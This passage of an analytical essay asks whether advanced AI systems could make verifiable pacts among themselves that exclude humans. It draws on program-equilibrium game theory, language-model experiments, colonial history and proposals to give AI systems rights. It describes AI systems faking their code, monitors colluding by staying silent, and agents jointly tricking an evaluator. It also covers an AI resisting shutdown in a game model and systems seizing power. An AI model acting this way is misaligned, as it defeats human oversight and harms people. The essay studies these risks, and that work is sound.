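The argument assumes that superintelligences can verify one another's promises, that humans cannot, and that the systems would gain more from a pact without humans. Game theorists have worked mainly on verification. Yudkowsky supports the claim about gains earlier in the list, where he argues that a system with no concern for people would lose resources by leaving them alive. That gives the 20 systems a motive to exclude humans. But the ability to make binding pacts does not determine who joins them, since 19 of the systems would have a similar motive to exclude the twentieth, and a weak member might prefer to ally with humans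 rather than wait to be excluded.

### A game between programs

The usual model for this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) includes the following payoffs in a larger example, with Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
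|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting either way, and so does Player 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each they would have gotten by cooperating.

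In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published an analysis of a different game, in which the players submit computer programs instead of choosing directly. Each program reads the other's code, then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs (*p*, *q*) is a **program equilibrium** if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. In symbols, if *U₁* is Player 1's payoff, then *U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q)* for every program *p′* that Player 1 could have submitted, and the same holds for Player 2.

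The simplest program that makes cooperation stable cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, the codes no longer match, so the remaining program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

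According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), other writers had described the exact-copy program before Tennenholtz. Its weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the original will defect against that copy, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). Barasz and colleagues expected a population of such programs to fight "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

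Programs that read each other can also support very unequal bargains. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general result that conditional programs can sustain any feasible division that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. With the payoffs above, for example, Player 1 could always cooperate while Player 2 defects a quarter of the time. Player 1 would average 1.5 and Player 2 would average 2.25. Each gets more than the 1 it could secure alone, so neither gains by breaking the deal if the other program would respond by defecting. The theory therefore gives no special support to the half shares in Yudkowsky's example.

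### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would cooperate with any program that was going to cooperate with it, however that program was written. It could check by running the other program, but if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any program as a number, so a statement about what a program will do becomes a statement about numbers, which the axioms may be able to prove. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

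FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is not obvious, because each program searches for a proof about what the other will do, and that depends on what the other can prove about it. Both cooperation and defection therefore seem consistent.

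According to Löb's theorem, a system of axioms can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of P in this system, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising, because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove that sentence for every P, including false ones.

For two FairBots, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
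2. The second program cooperates if there is a proof of A, so if A has a proof, B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each part. By step 2, if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 3, because it follows from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove "A and B".
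5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different axioms. Mutual defection does not arise in the same way because neither program searches for a proof that the other will defect.

Now suppose one player is a person, who has no readable code but sincerely promises to cooperate. The exact-copy program finds no match and defects. FairBot has no code to analyze, so it finds no proof that the person will cooperate and also defects. The person gets 0 for keeping the promise and 1 for breaking it. The table shows each program's payoff first.

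| Other player | Exact-copy program | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| The same program with a comment added | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| A program that always cooperates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A program that always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A player with no readable code who cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A player with no readable code who defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Barasz and colleagues considered it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it could have scored 3 by defecting. They designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, but exploits programs that always cooperate. To gain its cooperation, a player must be able to show that it would punish a defector, much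 as Lorimer asked whether a state had both the will and the power to reciprocate.

### Programs that behave unexpectedly

FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real machine can do. Critch and colleagues studied programs that stop searching at a fixed length. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), is essentially FairBot with a limit. Another, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), never defects against a program that was going to cooperate with it.

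When the search limit is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, though most people would expect the CUPODs to get along better. This again follows from Löb's theorem. Each CUPOD searches for a proof that the other will defect, and such a proof would cause both of them to defect, so the theorem guarantees that one exists. Critch and colleagues presented the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty and gave them five minutes to discuss it. About 95 percent guessed that the programs would defect.

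CUPOD's behavior also depends on its search limit. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection doesn't fit in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Unlike DUPOC, CUPOD cooperates with a player whose code it cannot read, because it finds no proof that the player will defect. Anyone can therefore exploit CUPOD by hiding their code and defecting, which gives them 3 and CUPOD 0. Designers who expect to meet hostile players have good reason to choose DUPOC, although it punishes honest players whose code it cannot read. Critch and colleagues add that DUPOC also defects against a cooperative program if the program's code is too tangled to analyze within the limit.

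They conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for a proof system of their own. In that system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols, so swapping them turns every proof into another proof of the same length. DUPOC and CUPOD are the same program with the symbols swapped, so they must do opposite things against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

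Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof. They also found that an example Critch and colleagues had labeled "easy" in the earlier paper was wrong. Some outcomes are still unknown because they depend on how long a proof one program needs to show that another program's search of similar length will fail, and mathematicians do not know that length in general.

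These results weaken the idea that two systems could read each other's code and see that they will cooperate. Even with complete access to very short programs, experts mispredicted the outcome or could not determine it. A superintelligence might make fewer mistakes, but it would also face far more complicated code. But the designers in these games could choose DUPOC once they knew the theorem, and Critch and colleagues think the results should extend to many kinds of reasoner. Such a reasoner must be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, describe numbers and computations in some language, and represent its derivations and the resources they use.

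### Why real systems may not be able to inspect each other

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so reading their source code reveals little about what they will do. Their behavior comes mostly from their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Lin and colleagues describe a "representational bottleneck" in which feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical, and the weights have no clear meaning to the receiving network. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, which are all FairBot needs, but nobody can currently prove that a large language model will keep a promise.

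Yudkowsky's answer is that the "giant inscrutable matrices" in point 25 of his list are inscrutable to humans. He expects superintelligences to understand what people cannot, and he allows for reasoning about probabilities as well as certainties. Critch and colleagues give some theoretical support for using probabilities. They describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with a chosen probability if it can prove that the other program will cooperate at least that often. If two such programs use a probability of 0.95, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time. But each program still needs a proof about the other's probabilities, and nobody knows how to get one from a network's weights. We cannot tell from the theorems or from current systems whether a superintelligence could.

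The code might also be fake. A system could show its partner a copy of itself that keeps its promises, then run a different version. It would benefit because it could defect while its partner cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. The researchers note that tests of behavior have a similar weakness, since a system that can tell a test from a real interaction can behave well in the test and defect afterward.

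Special hardware could help two AI systems verify each other's software. Phones already contain chips that hold secret keys the main operating system cannot read, and servers can use similar chips to certify which software they are running. The two systems could rely on such certificates only if both trusted the manufacturer, and people currently design and run the factories. They could instead build a new system together, with each watching the other, and hand it the resources they had agreed to share. This is close to Yudkowsky's version with the hidden superintelligence. Neither side would need to trust a copy of its partner's code, but each would still have to trust its own understanding of the new machine.

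Even authentic code describes a system only at the moment of inspection. A system that continues to learn or can rewrite itself may keep a promise today and break it next year. To make a lasting pact, the parties would have to prove that no later version of either system would break it, or give up the power to break it. This problem does not arise in Tennenholtz's game, because each program plays once, immediately after reading the other.

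Companies may not let a rival's AI system inspect their own. They guard their models' weights, partly because anyone who has the weights can copy the model or search it for weaknesses. Any technique that lets one AI verify another's intentions would probably also help companies understand what their own systems are doing, and may make it easier for people to catch AI systems plotting.

This objection depends on owners staying in control, since their refusal would no longer matter if the systems had already escaped. But escaped systems would find it harder to get trustworthy certificates about one another's hardware and software, because they would be running on whatever machines they had taken over. The systems could also have a lasting advantage over human overseers if they could read things in a network that human tools could not detect, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that advantage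 being large.

### Negotiating through delegates

Two parties can use a program equilibrium without revealing their own code or exposing their weaknesses. Each could write a small, readable program, or delegate, to negotiate for it and submit that program to a shared computer. The two delegates would read each other, reach a deal and report only the result. Each party would have a reason to make its delegate easy to understand, because a delegate that nobody could analyze would get no cooperation.

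This avoids the need to read the neural networks themselves. It also weakens the case that humans must be left out, since a person could submit a delegate too. But it does not solve the problem of enforcement, because a party can send a delegate that honestly promises to cooperate, then ignore the deal. The proofs work in Tennenholtz's game because the program's choice is the player's move, and nobody can take it back. In the world Yudkowsky describes, there may be no court or stronger power to hold the parties to what their delegates agreed. They would have to hand over resources in advance, put them under the delegates' control, or find some other reason to believe each other.

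Delegation also doesn't solve the problem of secret goals. To get a better deal, a system could give its delegate false instructions about what it wanted. This deception would make no difference in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because everyone knows the payoffs. It matters much more in bargaining over a large and varied set of resources, where each side's share may depend on what it claims to value.

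### Language models that read each other's programs

In 2025 researchers began to test these ideas with language models. In their experiments, an opaque neural network wrote a short program that anyone could read, and the program played the game in its place.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers checked the predictions by running the strategies. To stop models from recognizing familiar strategies by name, they also tested the models on versions with the comments removed or the names replaced by meaningless ones.

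The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time on the original code and 84 percent when all the names were meaningless. Others did much better when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40 to 80 percent on the original code. All the models were released by 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Strategies that included random choices were harder to predict.

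An accuracy of 88 percent could still be useful, though it is far from a proof. Suppose a player cooperates whenever it judges that the other will, and its judgments are right 88 percent of the time. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for being exploited, it would get 1.76 on average when it cooperates, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating does better than mutual defection whenever the player is right more than half the time. But this assumes that the errors are accidental. An opponent that knew what kinds of code the language model misjudges could write code of that kind, and the test did not include programs designed to fool a language model.

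In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against one another. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own color, but loses 2 when the opponent takes one of its coins. In each of 10 stages, each model wrote a program after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the two programs then played 10 rounds. While running, each program could also read its opponent's current code. The researchers repeated the procedure 10 times for each pairing.

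Each model received one of three instructions: to maximize its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. The deceptive models tried exploitation most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. All three types scored best against the cooperative models, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

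The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterward, because reading it became less useful as the models learned from previous stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The models cooperated mainly because they met repeatedly and could punish defection, as people can. The experiment does not show that they reached the kind of agreement that only readable code makes possible. The researchers acknowledge that the models had probably learned about such strategies in training, and that the experiment did not test formal proofs.

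The researchers simulated a population of models in which types that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximized their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established. Because the outcomes differed between the two games, they are weak evidence about which type would prevail elsewhere.

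Lin and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, had a language model read an opponent's program, write the best response it could, and improve that response using the score and automatic tests for errors. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid game in which players had to cooperate to gather food. Because the players in these games mostly shared an interest in finding a joint plan, the results show that models can use one another's code to coordinate, but are much weaker evidence about whether they would trust a partner with a reason to cheat.

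Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens between complete openness and complete secrecy. They used eight simple programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, rather than strategies chosen by language models. They worked out what each program would do against the others and varied how much information it had about its opponent. A program cooperated only if it was sufficiently likely, given that information, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under complete openness. More information generally led to more cooperation, both in the best available equilibrium and in a simulated population where successful programs spread, with small exceptions when the programs had very little information.

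Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning about safety plans that have AI systems monitor one another. If two systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct, cooperating means staying silent. The results suggest that designers could make such collusion less likely by limiting what the systems know about each other. The proofs required 159,000 lines of Lean code for programs that are each only a few lines long. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of that code over about two months.

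Systems may also cooperate without being able to prove anything about one another. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports by OpenAI and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on incidents involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to the reports, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

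## Would humans pass a membership test set by AI systems?

AI systems could agree to exclude people even if they never learned to prove anything about one another, as rival European governments did with Africans when they divided Africa. Some writers on the dangers of AI use this history as a warning.

### The colonial precedent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, hopes that AI systems will keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law will protect humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, responded by imagining a follower of Hanson in a Native American nation. The follower expects to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans, so his people will register as a nation, sign treaties and "rely on the same balance of power". Kokotajlo wrote that this man would have been "disastrously wrong". He expects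 AI systems with different goals, designs and owners to behave much as the Europeans did. They might compete furiously, and even fight, but still exclude humans from whatever deal they reach.

North American history largely supports him. For much of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy got good terms by dealing with both Britain and France, until France gave up Canada in 1763. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it handed over the land of nations that had fought on its side, and the treaty did not mention them. The Cherokee then did nearly everything Kokotajlo's prophet would have advised. They signed treaties with the United States, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and sued Georgia in the Supreme Court. In 1832, in a case brought by a missionary, the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government did not enforce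 the ruling. In 1838 American soldiers began forcing most of the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

But rivalry among the powers helped some weaker states. Siam kept its independence partly because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and France's rivalry with Britain helped Ethiopia join the League. A balance of power could protect a people while it lasted, but the rivals could end it without consulting the people it protected.

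Thane Ruthenis, who writes about how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, thinks enemies often side with each other against someone weaker because the strong can communicate with each other faster and more fully than with the weak. In his example, two hostile industrial nations reach the land of a small tribe, and a clever member of the tribe offers each of them help against the other. His offer is worth considering, but the two nations' representatives meet many times before he gets his next audience. They hint at his scheme to score points against each other, until each knows what he has offered the other. One nation then makes the other a better offer than he can, and they end up working together against the tribe without any loyalty to each other.

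This fits the Berlin Conference, which no African attended, better than it fits the conferences that outsiders did attend. The Ottoman delegate at Paris in 1856 and the Japanese delegates there in 1919 could make their case in person, but the other side had little reason to give way.

### A test with two parts

In the online debate about Yudkowsky's list, one participant described how AI systems might decide whom to spare. In this scenario, one system discovers a weapon that could kill every human and every rival system, but it has already bound itself not to use such a weapon against any agent that meets two conditions. The agent must be smart enough to inspect the system's code and confirm this promise, and must have "verifiably made the same binding precommitment". Some rival systems may meet both conditions, but the participant assumed that humans would not.

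The conditions resemble the will and the power to reciprocate, which Lorimer required of a state. The AI test also requires a candidate to understand the other side's promise, which is closer to Oppenheim's rule that a state and its subjects must understand international law. The tests differ most in the burden of proof. Lorimer presumed that a state had the will unless its religion or politics disproved it. An AI system applying the two-part test would make no such presumption, so a sincere person who could not prove their sincerity would fail.

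In one way this test is fairer than the nineteenth-century standard, because it has a definite threshold and a candidate's ancestry does not count. But the first condition, being able to read the system's code, is harder to justify than the second, binding oneself. A system could protect everyone who had bound themselves, including those who could not read its code. It might leave them out because a promise changes the behavior only of people who believe it, so the system would gain nothing by promising safety to someone who could not check. This reasoning assumes that code is the only evidence anyone would accept, but governments and merchants have usually judged one another by their past conduct and by what they stood to lose.

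The same participant also imagined a cruder pact, in which AI systems of similar ability cooperate against weaker agents. Humans could not qualify for that pact by becoming more trustworthy, because membership would depend on strength alone.

### Old requirements and possible AI counterparts

No society of AI systems exists, so any list of its entry requirements is a guess. But the nineteenth-century requirements mostly met some need of the existing members, and AI systems that dealt with one another might have similar needs. Their most important requirement would probably be computational legibility, which means that others can inspect a system in a form, such as source code, that lets them predict or prove what it will do. The table starts with Gong's five requirements and adds Oppenheim's rule that the existing members must consent.

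| Nineteenth-century requirement | What it did for members | Possible AI counterpart | Could humans meet it directly? | Through a trusted AI delegate? | Through institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of foreigners' lives and property | Kept merchants and goods safe | Leaving other members' hardware and resources alone | They can promise but not prove it | For resources the delegate controls | Yes, while the law lasts |
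| Organized government, some self-defense | Made promises hold outside the capital | Control over one's own copies, chips and power supply | No | Partly | Partly; no government speaks for all humans |
| Courts, codes, respect for international law | Made conduct predictable | Computational legibility | No | Yes, for the delegate's own conduct | Partly; anyone can read a law, but nobody can prove that officials will follow it |
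| Permanent envoys | Settled complaints quickly | Constant negotiation at machine speed | No | Yes | Slowly |
| "Civilized" customs | Made strangers familiar | Similar ways of writing or reasoning | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Consent of existing members | Kept control of entry | Consent of the AI systems | Not up to them | Not up to them | Only if humans control something the systems need |

Delegating to AI agents looks like the best way for humans to pass such a test. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a technology nonprofit's online book, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each program an AI agent to hand over their part of a project when the other's arrives, and each can read the other's program. It also warns that AI agents could "out-cooperate" humans because they can make binding commitments more easily.

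Alice's program is short enough for her to read, but she could not check whether a delegate clever enough to bargain with superintelligences could be trusted. If humans knew how to build such a delegate that reliably served them, they would have solved much of the problem that makes a pact among AI systems dangerous. China faced a milder version of the difficulty of trusting a delegate. In 1867 it hired Burlingame, the American minister who had recommended Wheaton's textbook, to represent it abroad. He understood Western diplomacy better than anyone else the court could send, and the treaty he signed in Washington in 1868 was friendlier than most. But he signed it without waiting for Beijing's approval, which came the following year.

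Institutions are slower but easier for humans to check. A bank lends to a company without being able to read its directors' minds, because a court can seize the company's assets if it defaults. The court must be stronger than either party, and the opposing argument about AI depends on whether such a court would survive.

### A shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want a place where people valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and did not rob them. They would not look for a weak and stupid population, or choose one by its answers to surveys about values. He thinks people should judge future robots the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, they would be more like retirees abroad,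 who mainly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, he writes, humans could have "a long and prosperous future".

Hanson also prefers enforcing contracts to proving values. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and every system they went on to create, had good values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says he thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. Humans would then not have to read the systems' code. But someone would still have to enforce the contracts after the younger generation had become much stronger.

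*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines Hanson's claim with a simple model in which a powerful system takes a human's property if the property's value to the system, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the human might produce with it. If machines can replace the human at once and use the resources far better, only the cost of stealing protects the human's property. Hanson's claim therefore depends on that cost being high. It could be high if confiscating human property made other systems fear for their own.

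The colonial record is discouraging on this point. European governments respected one another's property while confiscating land in Africa, and investors in Paris did not conclude that their own houses were at risk, because everyone could tell whom the law protected. In the debate over Yudkowsky's list, the participant who proposed the two-part test similarly argued that AI systems that had spent years under human law could negotiate a new law among themselves once they no longer needed humans.

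Hanson's argument would be stronger if human and AI property were hard to separate, for example because humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies. Egypt's Mixed Courts show how this can work. They heard cases involving Egyptian companies with foreign shareholders, so the Egyptian shareholders had a stake in a court that foreign governments wanted to keep. But the powers agreed in 1937 to give up those courts, and a shared interest among AI systems might end the same way.

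### Rights for AI systems as a basis for bargains

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make a more detailed case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have, so that peace with humans is more profitable for an AI system than war. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

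Salib and Goldstein begin with a prisoner's dilemma. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and a company that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or shut it down, which gives the system reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

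Suppose humans promised only not to delete AI systems or treat them in the worst ways, but still made them work for human ends. In the model, this moves part of the 5,000 that humans gain from a one-sided attack to the AI. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer exploiting an obedient AI to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A transfer of 1,500 satisfies both conditions. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because the two sides together need more than 4,000. So the promise can fail after a small change in assumptions that nobody knows how to measure.

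Contracts work differently because they create new value. Humans might trade computing power for a cure for a disease, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the agreement. Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce a single large contract not to go to war, since a side that had just lost everything could not sue. They rely instead on many small contracts, whose long-run benefits would outweigh what either side could seize.

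Salib and Goldstein state most of the limits of their argument themselves. Even with trade, mutual attack and lasting peace are both stable outcomes, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to choose it. Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. They could sell their labor even to a system that was better than them at every task, as long as its time on its chips was too valuable to spend on work such as maintaining servers. This works if the system is short of chips, which humans do not need to live. If it is short of energy, which humans do need, Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". And if a system can defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, they think granting it rights would make no difference.

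Salib and Goldstein would also attach conditions to the rights. AI systems might have to report how they used computing power and share copies of their weights. They might also have to refrain from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to reproduce and any comprehensive right to privacy, and expect penalties that would seem severe if applied to people. The systems would have a partial legal standing, somewhat like that of states in Lorimer's middle zone. They could trade and sign agreements, while humans inspected their conduct and decided whether they had complied. Humans would not have to let AI systems inspect their decisions in return.

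### Human promises to AI systems

Humans would also have to convince AI systems that they would keep such a bargain. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a problem for any right that humans would lose something by respecting. AI systems would know that a legislature can repeal a right, and that a government that expects to become the weaker side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think a promise to respect contract and property rights is more believable because humans would profit from keeping it. They point out that many countries protect the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants who cannot vote, and do not tax them into ruin.

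Employers in the United States profited from the work of Chinese laborers, who could not become citizens or vote, but Congress still broke the treaty of 1880 because excluding them was popular. The trade was worth having for the country as a whole, but the people who lost most from exclusion were not the voters who wanted it. AI systems might face the same problem if they took jobs from voters while earning money for companies.

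AI developers have made some small promises of their own. Early in 2025 researchers from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and Anthropic offered a Claude model money to spend as it wished if it would openly object to training it disagreed with, and they later gave the money to charities it had chosen. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promises begin a record that later systems could examine, but both cost little to keep, so they show little about what a company would do if keeping its word put it at risk.

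Salib and Goldstein would start early for a similar reason. If humans traded fairly with AI systems that were still too weak to threaten them, stronger systems would have better grounds to expect the same treatment. That record would partly make up for an AI system's inability to read a human's code. But the system could also read that the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee, which would give it reason to doubt human promises.

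### A preference for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested a more ordinary way in which AI systems might favor their own kind. They asked language models to choose between two versions of the same item, one described by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 consumer products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices.

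On average the models chose the AI-written version more often than human judges did. The gap was largest for products, where each of the five models chose GPT-4's description 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the human judges. Laurito and colleagues concluded that AI assistants used for buying or selecting work could favor AI agents, and people who use AI to write, over everyone else.

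The evidence is weaker for scientific papers. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (2024), human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60 percent of the time. The models may therefore have been responding to better writing. The judges were a small group of research assistants, and the researchers called this comparison preliminary. All five models are now several generations old.

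Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the stored counts to test whether each model preferred its own text by more than the general preference for AI-written text would predict. The difference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist. He also found that the order of the options strongly affected some choices. In one set of film summaries, GPT-3.5 picked the second option about nine times in ten. Because the researchers showed each pair in both orders, this bias would mostly have hidden a preference rather than created one.

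Other tests have found something that looks more like loyalty. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked chatbots to pair pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI models. GPT, Claude and Gemini each strongly favored themselves. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used it through the programmers' interface, possibly because the public chat product includes hidden instructions that tell the model which model it is. If so, a developer could change the effect by editing a few lines of text.

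These results don't show AI systems forming a society, because the models were choosing products and words rather than partners and had nothing at stake. The results do resemble Gong's requirement of "civilized" customs, under which Europeans trusted people whose manners they recognized. This version is much easier to meet than the original, since a seller can have a model rewrite an advertisement in seconds. A person who cannot afford the model, or who wants to write in their own voice, would be at a disadvantage.

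### How far the precedent carries over

In the nineteenth century the stronger party set the terms. For now humans run the courts, own the chips and write the rules for AI systems, so governments and AI companies are closer to the position of the European powers than any AI system is. The Ottoman capitulations are a better guide to how this could change, because they began as privileges that strong sultans could revoke and became treaties that weaker sultans could not escape. If humans give AI systems conditional rights, they would need to be able to enforce the conditions later. Salib and Goldstein accept that withdrawing the rights might be hard once AI systems were part of everyday life, though they expect that an attack by AI systems would unite people against the systems.

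The old standard was vague, but governments could work toward parts of it. Siam and Japan rewrote their legal codes and reorganized their courts within a few decades. A strict test of computational legibility would be clearer but harder to pass, because no reform can give a person readable source code. The precedent would fit better if AI systems accepted other evidence, such as a record of kept promises, property that humans would forfeit if they cheated, or a delegate that both sides could inspect. The AI systems would decide whether to accept such evidence, and nobody knows whether they would.

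Passing might not be enough to protect humans, either. Japan was a full member when its racial equality clause failed, and the Cherokee had a constitution, a treaty and a favorable judgment when soldiers forced them off their land. A test of trustworthiness can show an AI system that a bargain with humans would be safe, but it doesn't give the system a reason to want one. The AI system in Salib and Goldstein's example, which is short of energy, could believe every promise humans made and still gain more by taking their power stations than by bargaining.
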